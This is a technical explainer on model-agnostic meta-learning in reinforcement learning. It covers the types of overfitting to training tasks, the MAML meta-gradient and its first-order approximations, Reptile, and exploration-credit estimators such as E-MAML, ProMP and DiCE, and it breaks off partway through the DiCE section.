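# Model-agnostic meta-learning in reinforcement learning: fast adaptation to unseen environments and overfitting to the training tasks

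## Learning to adapt: tasks, initialisations and overfitting

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) is a method for finding good starting weights for a neural network. Training normally begins from random weights and needs a great deal of data for each new problem. MAML first trains on many related problems, searching for weights from which a new problem needs only a few more training steps and a little data. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced the method in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* and tested it on curve fitting, image classification and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works with any model that gradient descent can train.

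Learning to adapt is most attractive in reinforcement learning, because trial and error is slow and sometimes dangerous. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Every kitchen has its own layout and appliances, and learning each one from scratch could take weeks of random movements near a stove. Practice in many kitchens could teach the robot to adjust quickly to a new one. The survey also describes two drawbacks. The practice takes far more data than learning a single kitchen would, and a robot that has overfitted to its practice kitchens may do worse in other kinds of kitchen. Most of the dispute about MAML in reinforcement learning concerns this overfitting.

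### One robot, many speeds

One of Finn and colleagues' experiments uses a simulated cheetah, a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane and has to run at a target speed. At each time step the controller receives the *state* (roughly, the positions and velocities of the body and joints) and chooses an *action* (how hard to drive each joint). It then gets a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the current speed and the target, so a cheetah that runs at 1.0 when the target is 1.5 gets −0.5 for that step.

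An attempt, or *episode*, lasts 200 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, a cheetah that holds a velocity of 1.0 when the target is 1.5 earns a return of −100, and a perfect run earns 0.

The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a given state. In this experiment it is a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *value function* of a policy as the expected return from a state when the agent follows that policy from there on. A cheetah lying on its back is in a low-value state even if its next few actions are sensible.

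Training means changing the network's weights θ so that the expected return rises. Nobody can simply differentiate the return, because the simulator's physics are unknown to the learner. A *policy gradient* gets round this with samples. The agent runs some episodes, with a little randomness in its actions, and then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable:

∇J(θ) ≈ average over episodes of Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · (Gₜ − b)

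Here J is the expected return, π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability of the action that the agent took in state sₜ, and Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. The baseline b, usually an estimate of the value function, reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. The estimate is still noisy, and Finn and colleagues used 20 episodes, or up to 4,000 time steps, for a single gradient step on the cheetah. Each step changes the policy, so the next step needs fresh episodes.

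### Tasks and the two loops

A *task* is one environment, defined formally as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next (the dynamics), a distribution of starting states, a reward function, an episode length and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each target speed is a separate task for the cheetah, with the same body and physics but a different reward. Other families of tasks vary the dynamics, for instance by changing the weight of a limb.

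The *task distribution* is the probability distribution from which tasks are drawn. For the cheetah, it is uniform over target speeds between 0 and 2. The *training tasks* are available for practice, and researchers measure adaptation on held-out *test tasks*. Each task corresponds to a single example in ordinary machine learning.

Learning happens at two levels. In the *inner loop*, the agent starts from the *initialisation* (the shared starting weights), collects a few episodes on one task and takes one or a few gradient steps. The *outer loop* goes over many training tasks and changes the initialisation so that the inner loop produces better policies. MAML does this by differentiating the return after adaptation with respect to the initialisation.

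The adapting policy does not receive the cheetah's target speed as an input. Only a comparison policy, which Finn and colleagues call an oracle, does. The adapting policy has to infer the target from the rewards, so its first episodes serve partly to gather information about the environment.

Gradient-based adaptation, as in MAML, changes the network's weights with gradient steps on data from the new task. Context-based adaptation leaves the weights fixed and changes the policy's behaviour through a stored summary of recent experience, such as the recurrent memory in RL² or the inferred task variable in PEARL.

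*CoRMA*, a 2026 paper on robotic assembly, still divides the field along these lines. Beck and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the robot cook. A gradient-based cook may touch a hot stove several times before it has enough episodes for a useful gradient, while a context-based cook can learn to touch it only once. But if neither had encountered a stove in training, the gradient-based cook could still learn to use one, given enough data, and the context-based cook probably could not. Results for one family are therefore weak evidence about the other.

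### How unfamiliar is the test task?

"Unseen environment" can mean several things, and papers do not always specify which. Suppose the cheetah has practised running at 40 particular speeds between 0 and 2.

- **A training task met again.** The target is one of the 40, with fresh episodes.
- **A fresh draw from the same distribution.** The target is a new speed between 0 and 2, say 1.27.
- **An out-of-distribution task.** The training distribution would never produce the target, or would produce it only rarely. A speed of 3 is an example.

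*Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2021) presents a theory of supervised learning that treats "recurring" and "unseen" tasks separately. The standard assumption in the field is that test tasks are new but come from the same source as the training tasks.

Under any of these conditions, tasks can differ in two ways. In *parametric variation*, a few numbers, such as a target speed, describe the differences. A *new kind of task* differs in more than such numbers. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this distinction with a benchmark of 50 simulated jobs for a robot arm. Two versions of "reach the puck" differ only in the puck's position, but a few numbers cannot describe the difference between "reach the puck" and "open the window". The easiest test in the benchmark uses one job, with 50 object and goal positions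 for training and 50 others for testing. In the hardest, the robot trains on 45 jobs and must then quickly learn jobs of other kinds.

The cheetah at speed 3 is out of distribution, but it is only a parametric variation. The held-out jobs in Meta-World are harder to classify. Yu and colleagues assume that training and test jobs come from one broad distribution of tabletop jobs for a robot arm, which would make a held-out job a fresh draw. If the 45 practice jobs are taken to be the whole distribution, a held-out job is out of distribution. With so few kinds of job there is no good way to settle this, and it is usually more informative to say which jobs were used for training and which for testing. Current work such as *METTA* (2026), which presents a memory-based method, gives separate Meta-World results for job families that the agent practised on and for held-out families.

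Yu and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect an agent that has only practised running at different speeds to learn quickly how to open a door, because its training tasks are too narrow.

### What can go wrong

The *generalisation gap* is performance after adaptation on the training tasks minus performance after adaptation on the test tasks. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the gap the same way for policies that do not adapt, and their warnings also apply here. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it is equally bad everywhere. The gap also means little if the training and test tasks have rewards on different scales. For example, a cheetah that stands still loses 100 points over an episode when the target is 0.5 and 600 when the target is 3. They recommend using the gap only as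 a supplement to the test score.

A large gap can arise in two ways, for which Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, give the clearest definitions.

In *memorisation overfitting*, the initialisation already solves the training tasks, so the adaptation data are ignored. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) formalises the extreme case as I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0, which means that once the input x* and the trained weights θ are fixed, the adaptation data D carry no information about the prediction ŷ*. For the cheetah, this means the policy acts the same way in a given state whatever happened in the earlier episodes.

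This can only happen if a single policy can solve all the training tasks at once. Rajendran and colleagues call tasks *mutually exclusive* when no single model can do so, as when one task labels dogs 0 and cats 1 and another reverses the labels. The cheetah cannot see its target speed, so the same state calls for different actions at targets of 0.5 and 1.5, which makes those tasks mutually exclusive. But if every training speed comes with an arbitrary code that the policy can see, such as a coloured light, the policy can learn "red means 0.5, blue means 1.5" and no longer needs its rewards. It then cannot work out the target speed in a test task with a green light. Yu and colleagues worried about a subtler version in Meta-World, where an agent could learn that any object in one spot is a door and any object in another is a drawer. They vary the positions within every job partly for this reason.

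A policy can sometimes ignore the adaptation data and still perform well. If it received the target speed as an input, it might run correctly at speeds it had never trained on, without adapting. Yin and colleagues therefore count memorisation as a problem only where a new task requires the adaptation data. In that case MAML can in principle still recover, since its inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, but the gradient steps start from weights that the outer loop has not trained for adaptation.

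*Learner overfitting* is closer to overfitting in the everyday sense. Adaptation works on the training tasks but fails on new ones. For example, if a cheetah trains only at target speeds of 0.5 and 1.5, with no lights, the outer loop may find an initialisation from which one gradient step switches the policy to either a slow gait or a fast one. When the target is 1.0, the policy still switches to one of those two gaits. The agent has learned to use the data, but only to choose between them. According to Rajendran and colleagues, learner overfitting can happen whether or not the tasks are mutually exclusive.

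A policy can also *underfit the task set*, doing badly on the training tasks even after adaptation, especially when those tasks are varied. Yu and colleagues found that the algorithms they tried could learn the Meta-World tasks one at a time reasonably well but struggled with as few as ten together.

### Reading the failures from scores

Measuring performance before and after adaptation, on both training and test tasks, gives four scores that largely distinguish these cases. **The numbers in the table below are invented.** They are scaled so that 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of a policy trained at length on that one task, which makes tasks with different reward scales comparable.

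| Invented case | Training tasks, before | Training tasks, after | Test tasks, before | Test tasks, after | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation works | 25 | 90 | 24 | 85 | 5 |
| No adaptation needed | 88 | 89 | 85 | 86 | 3 |
| Memorisation overfitting | 88 | 90 | 15 | 22 | 68 |
| Learner overfitting | 25 | 90 | 22 | 35 | 55 |
| Underfitting | 12 | 24 | 11 | 20 | 4 |

The first column separates memorisation from learner overfitting, which the last two columns cannot do because both problems produce a poor test score and a wide gap. A policy that scores 88 on the training tasks before it receives any adaptation data must be relying on something other than that data. Yin and colleagues used this sign in image classification, taking high accuracy on the training tasks before adaptation, together with low accuracy on test tasks, as evidence of memorisation. *Improving Meta-learning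 for Low-resource Text Classification and Generation via Memory Imitation* (2022) applies a similar check to text tasks, comparing the loss before and after adaptation and treating a small improvement as a warning.

A small improvement is not enough on its own to show overfitting, though. The policy in the second row improves by one point but has not overfitted, because it also does well on the test tasks. The underfitted policy improves by only 12 points on its training tasks, but it has learned little in the first place.

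Underfitting is the case most often mislabelled. Its test score of 20 is slightly below the 22 in the memorisation row, and someone who saw only those two figures might call both overfitting. But the underfitted policy scores only 24 on its training tasks, and its gap of 4 is even narrower than the gap in the successful case. A low test score therefore does not by itself show overfitting, because the training score may be low too. In that case the remedy is more capacity, better optimisation or longer training, whereas an overfitted learner would more likely need more varied tasks. The same distinction appears in Fallah and colleagues' analysis of supervised learning, which splits the expected test error into a generalisation error, a training error and a remainder that is never positive, so a large test error can come from either of the first two.

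The "before" columns are harder to interpret in reinforcement learning, because the initial policy has to collect the data for its own adaptation. Beck and colleagues note that when the first episodes do not count towards the final score, it may be best to take risks and explore in them. A cheetah that tries several speeds in its first episodes will score badly in them but may learn its target speed faster. A low score before adaptation can therefore be a sign of a good initialisation.

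How to interpret the gap also depends on which test tasks the table uses. If they are fresh draws from the training distribution, a gap of 55 is good evidence that the learner has overfitted to its training tasks. If they are out of distribution, the learner may have overfitted, or the test tasks may require something that practice on the training distribution could not have taught, as when a learner trained on a running cheetah is tested on a closed drawer. Reporting a score on fresh draws alongside the out-of-distribution score is the obvious way to distinguish these explanations.

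## How MAML trains an initialisation

Each round of MAML's outer loop runs the inner loop on several tasks. Write θ for the initialisation and Lᵢ(θ) for the loss on task i, which is the squared error in curve fitting and minus the expected return in reinforcement learning. Finn and colleagues' algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task i, collect a small data set Dᵢ and compute the gradient of the loss at θ.
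3. Take an inner step, θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where α is the inner step size.
4. Collect fresh data from the same task and compute the loss of the adapted weights, Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ).
5. Update the initialisation, θ ← θ − β∇θ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ), where β is the outer step size.

The algorithm then discards the adapted weights and starts the next round from the new θ, so the only lasting effect of a round is a small change to the initialisation. In the image experiments, each round covered between 2 and 32 tasks, and training ran for 60,000 rounds. The cheetah policies trained for at most 500 rounds of 40 tasks each.

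Step 4 uses fresh data because the aim is to do well on the whole task, and Dᵢ contains only a few examples from it. If Dᵢ were also used in step 4, an initialisation from which one gradient step fits ten points perfectly would score well even if the fitted curve were wrong everywhere else. In reinforcement learning, the adapted policy collects the fresh data.

### Where the second derivative comes from

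Step 5 needs the gradient of Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ) with respect to θ, and the loss depends on θ only through θ′ᵢ. Suppose θ shifts by a small amount δ. The adapted weights shift by δ too, but they also shift because the inner gradient now comes from a slightly different place. The gradient changes by Hᵢδ, where Hᵢ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ, which measures its curvature. So θ′ᵢ moves by δ − αHᵢδ, or (I − αHᵢ)δ, where I is the identity matrix. The chain rule then gives the meta-gradient for one task:

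∇θ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ) = (I − αHᵢ) ∇Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

The right-hand factor is the ordinary gradient at the adapted weights. The left-hand factor converts it into a gradient with respect to the starting point. Where the curvature is high, this factor is small because the inner step cancels most of any shift in the starting point.

When MAML trains a policy, the signs in the meta-gradient change because the learner maximises the return instead of minimising a loss. Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026), in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, write the meta-gradient as (I + α∇²J(θ)) ∇J(θ + α∇J(θ)), where J is the expected return.

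With K inner steps, the meta-gradient is the gradient at the final weights multiplied by one factor of (I − αH) for each step, where H is the Hessian at the weights where that step began. The cheetah policy has more than 10,000 weights, so its Hessian has more than 100 million entries. Software never writes this matrix out, because it needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector, which it can get by differentiating the inner product of the gradient with that vector. The whole chain still takes considerable time and memory, and Zhang, Mountain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* that both grow in proportion to K. Finn and colleagues trained with between one and five inner steps.

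### Two tasks and one weight

A model with a single weight θ is enough to show what this training does. The model is trained on two equally likely tasks with losses of the form a(θ − c)²/2, where c is the best weight for the task and the curvature a sets how fast gradient descent learns it. The slow task has a = 1 and c = 0, and the fast task has a = 3 and c = 4. The inner step size is 0.25.

The gradient is a(θ − c), so one inner step multiplies the distance from θ to c by (1 − αa). This factor is 0.75 for the slow task and 0.25 for the fast one. Three training methods pull θ towards 0 and 4 with different strengths.

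*Joint training* minimises the summed loss with no inner loop, as in the first stage of multi-task pretraining with fine-tuning. Each task pulls θ with strength a, so the strengths are 1 and 3, and θ settles at 3. *First-order MAML*, which Finn and colleagues proposed alongside the full method, needs less computation because it takes the gradient at the adapted weights and leaves out the factor (I − αH). The strengths are a(1 − αa), which is 0.75 for both tasks, so θ settles at 2, halfway between the two optima. Full MAML includes the factor, so the strengths are a(1 − αa)², or 0.5625 and 0.1875, and θ settles at 1.

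| Method | Pull of slow task | Pull of fast task | θ settles at | Summed loss before adaptation | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.625 |
| First-order MAML | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| MAML | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 1 | 14 | 1.125 |

MAML has by far the worst loss before adaptation and the best loss after it. It places the initialisation closer to the slow task's best weight, because one step covers most of the distance for the fast task but not for the slow one. From θ = 1, the fast task starts 3 away from its best weight and the slow task starts 1 away, and after one step both are 0.75 away. From the joint-training solution, the fast task ends only 0.25 away, but the slow one is still 2.25 away. More inner steps strengthen the effect. With two steps, the strengths become a(1 − αa)⁴, and MAML settles at 1/7, very close to the slow task's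 best weight.

This reweighting occurs for quadratic losses in general. Charles and Konečný (2021) proved in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* that on such losses MAML and its relatives are equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on a substitute loss, in which each task's curvature is multiplied by a factor like those above. The paper measures accuracy before adaptation, and the substitute loss leads to a less accurate point, as in the column that runs from 6 to 14.

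Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, analysed when the shift improves performance, using linear regression on a mixture of easy (fast to learn) and hard (slow to learn) tasks. Let R be the distance between the centres of the two groups' best weights, and r the spread of the hard tasks' best weights. With plenty of adaptation data and hard tasks that are much slower than the easy ones, joint training's excess loss after one step is about 1 + R²/r times MAML's. MAML therefore gains most when the hard tasks' best weights are close together and far from those of the easy tasks. If every task learns at the same speed, the two methods converge to the same point and MAML's extra computation brings no benefit.

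The table assumes an exact inner gradient, which requires plenty of adaptation data. If the two tasks are linear regressions with one input and the inner step uses m random examples, Collins and colleagues' formula adds 2α²a³/m to each task's pull. That term is 27 times larger for the fast task, because a noisy step on a steep loss can land far from the target, so starting close to it helps. With ten examples MAML settles at 1.91 instead of 1, and with five at 2.38. Policy gradients are noisier than this, so the table probably overstates how far MAML moves towards slow tasks in reinforcement learning.

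Collins and colleagues also tested the idea on image classification. Easy tasks had two classes with ten labelled images each, and hard tasks had twenty classes with one image each. When half the training tasks were hard, MAML scored 17.9% on hard tasks with new classes, compared with 8.6% for joint training and 5% for guessing. On easy tasks, MAML scored 84.3% and joint training 76.5%. MAML's advantage on hard tasks depended on having enough of them in training. When only one training task in a hundred was hard, MAML scored 11.8% on hard tasks and joint training 8.2%.

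### What first-order MAML and Reptile leave out

First-order MAML replaces (I − αH) with I. It still runs the inner loop and takes the gradient at the adapted weights, but it treats the inner step as a displacement that does not depend on θ. In the two-task example, this makes it stop too early, at θ = 2. From there, adapting to the slow task gives 1.5, where the gradient is 1.5, and adapting to the fast task gives 3.5, where the gradient is −1.5, so the two gradients cancel. Full MAML first multiplies them by 0.75 and 0.25 respectively, which leaves a total of 0.75, so it continues towards the slow task.

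*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019) showed that this is a general limit for non-convex losses. MAML can find points where the meta-gradient is arbitrarily small, but first-order MAML can only guarantee a meta-gradient of the order of ασ, where σ measures how much the tasks' gradients differ. The error is negligible if the inner step α is small or the tasks are alike. In the example, cutting α from 0.25 to 0.05 brings the two methods to 2.91 and 2.82, which are nearly the same, but it also brings both close to joint training.

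Beikmohammadi and colleagues showed that, for policy gradients, this kind of bound is not just the result of a loose proof. They constructed cases in which first-order MAML converges to a point where the true meta-gradient is non-zero and proportional to α. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the missing guarantee motivated two later methods. Hessian-free MAML, from Fallah and colleagues' convergence paper, recovers MAML's guarantees using only first derivatives. Implicit MAML replaces the chain of inner steps with a formula that holds at the end of adaptation, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

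Other methods keep part of the product. Truncated MAML keeps the factors for the last few inner steps and drops the rest. Zhang and colleagues expand the product and keep the terms with the fewest Hessians, which a computer can calculate in parallel. They prove that, if the inner steps are small enough, the error falls much faster than under truncation as they keep more terms. With two inner steps and one Hessian product, their estimate is closer than truncation on the slow task, where the exact factor is 0.5625, truncation gives 0.75 and their estimate is 0.5. It is further off on the fast task, where αa is 0.75. There the exact factor is 0.0625, truncation gives 0.25 and their estimate is −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

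*Reptile* is simpler than any of these. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proposed it while they were all at OpenAI. It draws a task, runs k steps of ordinary training from θ to reach some weights θ̃, and moves the initialisation part of the way there:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

Reptile discards the second derivatives, as first-order MAML does, and also drops the separate set of fresh data. With one inner step (k = 1) it is identical to joint training, but with more steps it differs. On the two-task example it settles at 3 with one inner step, 2.73 with two and 2.27 with five, and it approaches 2, the midpoint between the two best weights, as the number of steps grows. This agrees with an informal argument by Nichol and colleagues, who suggest that Reptile moves towards the point with the smallest average squared distance to the tasks' solutions. However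 many inner steps it takes, Reptile stays above 2 and so does not reach MAML's solution at 1.

Why, then, do methods that throw away second derivatives adapt at all? Nichol and colleagues answer with a Taylor expansion. A gradient taken after a step already carries information about curvature, because the curvature is what changed it. Suppose each task supplies two batches of data. MAML and first-order MAML adapt on one and evaluate on the other, and Reptile takes a step on each. For small α, the outer loop on average subtracts a multiple of these expressions from the weights:

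- MAML: G − 2αC
- first-order MAML: G − αC
- Reptile: 2G − αC

G is the gradient of the average loss, and joint training follows only this term. The outer loop subtracts the expressions, so the minus sign in front of C means that the weights move along C. That raises the inner product of the gradients from the two batches, a measure of how far they agree, so a step on one batch does more to reduce the loss on the other. All three methods contain both terms, but the weight on C relative to G is 2α for MAML, α for first-order MAML and α/2 for Reptile. The single-weight example has the same pattern, since G is a(θ − c), C is a²(θ − c), and the expansion of a(1 − αa)² begins with a − 2αa².

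The expansion treats the batches as independent samples, and the same group tested what happens when they overlap. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, first-order MAML lost accuracy when the batch for the outer gradient repeated images from the inner steps. It stayed accurate when that batch came from separate images, which supports using fresh data in step 4. Reptile stayed accurate without this separation.

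Reptile's update has since been used in language-model training. *Task Vector Descent* (Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trained models on long runs of text from one source after another and applied only a fraction of the weight change from each run. Intermediate fractions often gave better average performance across sources than applying the whole change, especially after long runs. The aim was a model that retains what it has learned, whereas Reptile is meant to find a good starting point for learning. In reinforcement learning, Nichol and colleagues had only negative results with Reptile in 2018, which they attributed to the strength of joint training as a baseline.

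### The 2017 results in supervised learning

Finn and colleagues compared full and first-order MAML on MiniImageNet, a set of photographs with 64 classes for training and 24 others for testing. In each test task, the network must tell five new classes apart. With one labelled example per class, full MAML reached 48.70% and first-order MAML 48.07%, with 95% confidence intervals of nearly two points either way. With five examples per class, they reached 63.11% and 63.15%. An ordinary classifier with fine-tuning scored 28.86% with one example and 49.79% with five. First-order MAML drops the second derivatives, which made the network computation about a third faster.

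Finn and colleagues suggested that the second derivatives might be close to zero because ReLU networks are almost linear over short distances. Nichol and colleagues' expansion offers another explanation, that the first-order method keeps half of the useful term. Neither explanation implies that the two methods always tie. On Omniglot tasks with twenty characters and one example of each, Nichol and colleagues reported 95.8% for full MAML and 89.4% for the first-order version. The inner step size was 0.1, ten times the value on MiniImageNet, with five inner steps in both cases. The ασ limit would predict a larger gap with a larger step. This is weak evidence, though, because the easier Omniglot tasks with five characters used a step size of 0.4, and the two methods scored within half a point of each other, both above 98%. The near-tie on MiniImageNet comes from one data set with small inner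 steps, and it should not be assumed to hold for policies without a test.

The other supervised experiment was curve fitting. Each task is a sine wave with its own amplitude, between 0.1 and 5, and its own phase, between 0 and π. The network gets a few points on the curve and has to predict the rest. No single curve can fit all the tasks, so the design rules out memorisation overfitting. Finn and colleagues trained with one inner step on ten points, then tested with five points. MAML's mean squared error was 0.67 after one gradient step and 0.35 after ten. Multi-task pretraining with fine-tuning gave 2.41 and 2.19. They also averaged the weights of 500 networks, each trained on a separate sine wave, and the best version of this gave 2.91 and 2.71.

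Two details of the experiment are more informative than the scores. When all the given points lay in one half of the range, the MAML network could still draw the wave in the other half, so the initialisation had captured something of the general shape of sine waves. The error also kept falling over ten steps, although training had optimised only for the first. However, the baseline is weak because joint training learns the average curve, which is zero everywhere in Nichol and colleagues' version of the problem, where the phase covers a full cycle. Pretraining is a stronger baseline when the training tasks have more in common.

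### Two readings of a learned initialisation

Finn and colleagues described what MAML learns in two ways. The first is that the initialisation is *sensitive*, meaning that a small step along a task's gradient changes the behaviour a great deal. The second is that it holds *features*, internal representations that suit all the tasks, such as the periodic shape of a sine wave, so adaptation only has to adjust how the last layer uses them. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, turned these into rival hypotheses: the representations either change substantially during the inner loop (*rapid learning*) or hardly change (*feature reuse*). Their experiments, mostly on images, favour feature reuse.

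The two readings suggest different reasons for failure on an unfamiliar task. If the initialisation works through features, a few gradient steps will fail when the new task needs a feature that no training task required, as opening a drawer might after training on pushing. If it works through sensitivity, the outer loop has made gradient steps improve performance on the training tasks, but this doesn't ensure that steps on a different sort of task will go in a useful direction.

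There are other possibilities besides these two. The single-weight model has no features to reuse, yet MAML cuts its loss after adaptation from 2.625 to 1.125 just by choosing a better starting point. Collins and colleagues likewise note that MAML improves their regression results without learning a representation.

Zhang and colleagues recall an earlier result that taking a few gradient steps from θ is approximately the same as fitting the task fully under a Gaussian prior centred on θ, which penalises moving away from it. For the two quadratic tasks the match is exact. One step with α = 0.25 gives the same weight as minimising the task's loss plus λ(φ − θ)²/2 over φ, where φ is the adapted weight and λ is 3 for the slow task and 1 for the fast one. On this view, a short inner loop keeps the learner near its initialisation whatever the new task is. That helps when the data are few and the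 task's best weights lie nearby, but does more harm the farther away they are.

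## Adapting policies and value functions

In reinforcement learning, the initial policy collects its own adaptation data, whereas in curve fitting the ten adaptation points are the same for any initialisation. Adaptation can therefore fail in a way it could not on the quadratic tasks. Weights that solve the task may be one accurate gradient step away, but if the policy never earns a reward, its data can't be used to estimate that step. The initial policy therefore has to be close to useful weights and explore well enough to reveal which task it is in.

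### The policy-gradient algorithm

The policy version of Finn and colleagues' method keeps the two loops. For each task in a batch:

1. The initial policy runs K episodes (20 for the cheetah).
2. A plain policy gradient, known as REINFORCE, gives one inner step, θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ), with α = 0.1.
3. The adapted policy runs new episodes on the same task.

The outer loop then changes θ to raise the returns in step 3. A second inner step would need another set of episodes. Finn and colleagues trained with a single inner step. When they tested several steps, halving the step size after the first worked better.

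The method needs little data to adapt to a new task but far more to train. If each adapted policy also runs 20 episodes, a round of 40 cheetah tasks takes up to 320,000 time steps, and 500 rounds take up to 160 million.

Finn and colleagues used *trust-region policy optimisation* (TRPO) for the outer update. TRPO limits how much one update can change the policy's action probabilities, because episodes collected with the old policies are a poor guide to policies that behave very differently. To apply this limit, TRPO uses the second derivatives of a measure of the change. The adapted policy already contains a gradient, so computing these exactly would require third derivatives. Finn and colleagues instead approximated them with finite differences, which compare gradients at nearby points.

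### Credit for the first episodes

The meta-gradient for a policy is (I + α∇²J(θ))∇J(θ′), by the same chain rule as in supervised learning. What changes is the second derivative. The expected return J is an average over episodes, and θ affects how probable each episode is. Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *ProMP*, work this out in full. Let τ be an episode that the initial policy runs, R(τ) its return, and log π(τ; θ) the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. Write g(τ) = R(τ)∇log π(τ; θ) for the gradient that this one episode contributes to the inner step, and g′ for the gradient of the return at the adapted weights. Then

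∇θ J(θ′) = g′ + α E[R(τ) ∇² log π(τ; θ)] g′ + α E[(g(τ) · g′) ∇ log π(τ; θ)]

The expectations E are over episodes of the initial policy. Keeping only the term g′ gives first-order MAML. The middle term is the curvature that remains if the first episodes are treated as fixed data, like the points on a sine wave in a regression task.

The last term has no counterpart in curve fitting. It has the form of an ordinary policy gradient, with the inner product g(τ) · g′ in place of the return. An episode becomes more probable if the gradient it contributed points in a direction that helps the adapted policy. The term therefore trains the initial policy to collect useful data, even if other behaviour would earn a higher return during collection.

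Suppose a policy with one weight θ chooses between two levers, one with a reward of 100 and the other with no reward. It pulls the rewarded lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so its expected return is 100p. At p = 0.1, the first derivative of the return is 100p(1 − p) = 9, and the second is 100p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 7.2. With α = 0.1, the factor that multiplies g′ is 1 + 0.1 × 7.2 = 1.72. A larger θ makes the policy pull the rewarded lever more often in the first episodes, so the inner gradient grows and adaptation takes a longer step.

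Holding the first episodes fixed leaves only the middle term. The second derivative is then −100p²(1 − p) = −0.9, which has the wrong sign, and the factor is 0.91. With a baseline equal to the average reward, the middle term is zero and the factor is 1, so the method, though meant to be second-order, reduces to first-order MAML.

### Why the first implementation was biased

The original code for MAML with policies left the exploration term out of the meta-gradient. Programmers usually implement a policy gradient by writing a *surrogate loss*, the log-probabilities of the actions multiplied by the sampled returns, and letting the software differentiate it. Differentiating once gives the correct policy gradient on average. MAML differentiates twice, and in the second pass the software treats the sampled episodes as constants, so the exploration term disappears. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues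 (2018), in *DiCE*, and Rothfuss and colleagues both trace the missing terms to the 2017 implementation. Rothfuss and colleagues add that the theory of MAML is sound and that only the code departs from it.

More data does not remove this error, because the estimate is wrong even on average. Its harm depends on the task. The cheetah's rewards reveal the target speed in almost any episode, so an initial policy that gets no credit for exploring can still collect informative data. In a maze with one reward at the exit, most episodes reveal very little.

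### E-MAML: credit for the whole batch

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proposed E-MAML, which starts from a different description of the inner step. The adapted weights are a function of the particular episodes that the initial policy happened to run. Differentiating the average over those episodes adds a term to the original MAML gradient:

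R(τ′) Σₙ ∇ log π(τₙ; θ)

Here τ₁ to τ_N are the initial policy's episodes and τ′ is an episode of the adapted policy. If the adapted policy does well, all the actions the initial policy took become more probable. The added term does not include the returns of the initial policy's episodes, so the initial policy can give up reward to gather information.

E-MAML's weakness is that all N episodes share one score. If 19 of 20 episodes were useless and one found the goal, the update reinforces all 20 equally, and only averaging over many batches distinguishes the useful episode from the rest. Rothfuss and colleagues therefore argue that MAML's own formulation, estimated correctly, assigns credit better. In a one-dimensional test with the goal at 1 or −1 and a two-weight policy, MAML's formulation moved to the optimum faster and more steadily than E-MAML.

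MAML's formula describes an inner step along the exact gradient, averaged over all possible episodes, but a real agent steps along an estimate from 20 episodes, as E-MAML's objective describes. Rothfuss and colleagues treat the two objectives as one with different gradients, a simplification that is reasonable when the number of episodes, N, is large but less so when it is small.

Stadie and colleagues tested E-MAML in a grid world they built, called Krazy World. They rejected the half-cheetah benchmark because a linear policy can solve it. In Krazy World, the meaning of the tile colours and the effect of the controls change from task to task, so the agent has to find out which tiles give rewards, kill it or block its way. They trained on 32 worlds and tested on 64 others, with one gradient step in each. E-MAML learned faster than MAML and visited more of the tile types at test time, but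 MAML eventually reached about the same score. The difference was larger in mazes of 20 by 20 squares, where MAML mostly learned to avoid hitting walls and E-MAML occasionally solved a maze. RL², which adapts through a recurrent memory, also did better than MAML in the mazes.

The final scores in Krazy World were close, which suggests that leaving out the extra term mainly increased the amount of training data needed. Stadie and colleagues had expected the term to make the policy more exploratory, but they call that interpretation "an open question".

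### DiCE and ProMP: less bias or less noise

Foerster and colleagues designed DiCE, a loss that software can differentiate correctly any number of times. It multiplies each reward by exp(ℓ − stop(ℓ)), where ℓ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions taken so far and *stop* tells the software to treat its argument as a constant. The factor always equals e⁰ = 1, so it doesn't change the value of the loss, but each differentiation contributes another ∇ℓ, which accounts for the effect of θ on the sampling. They prove that the resulting estimates are correct on average for derivatives of every order.

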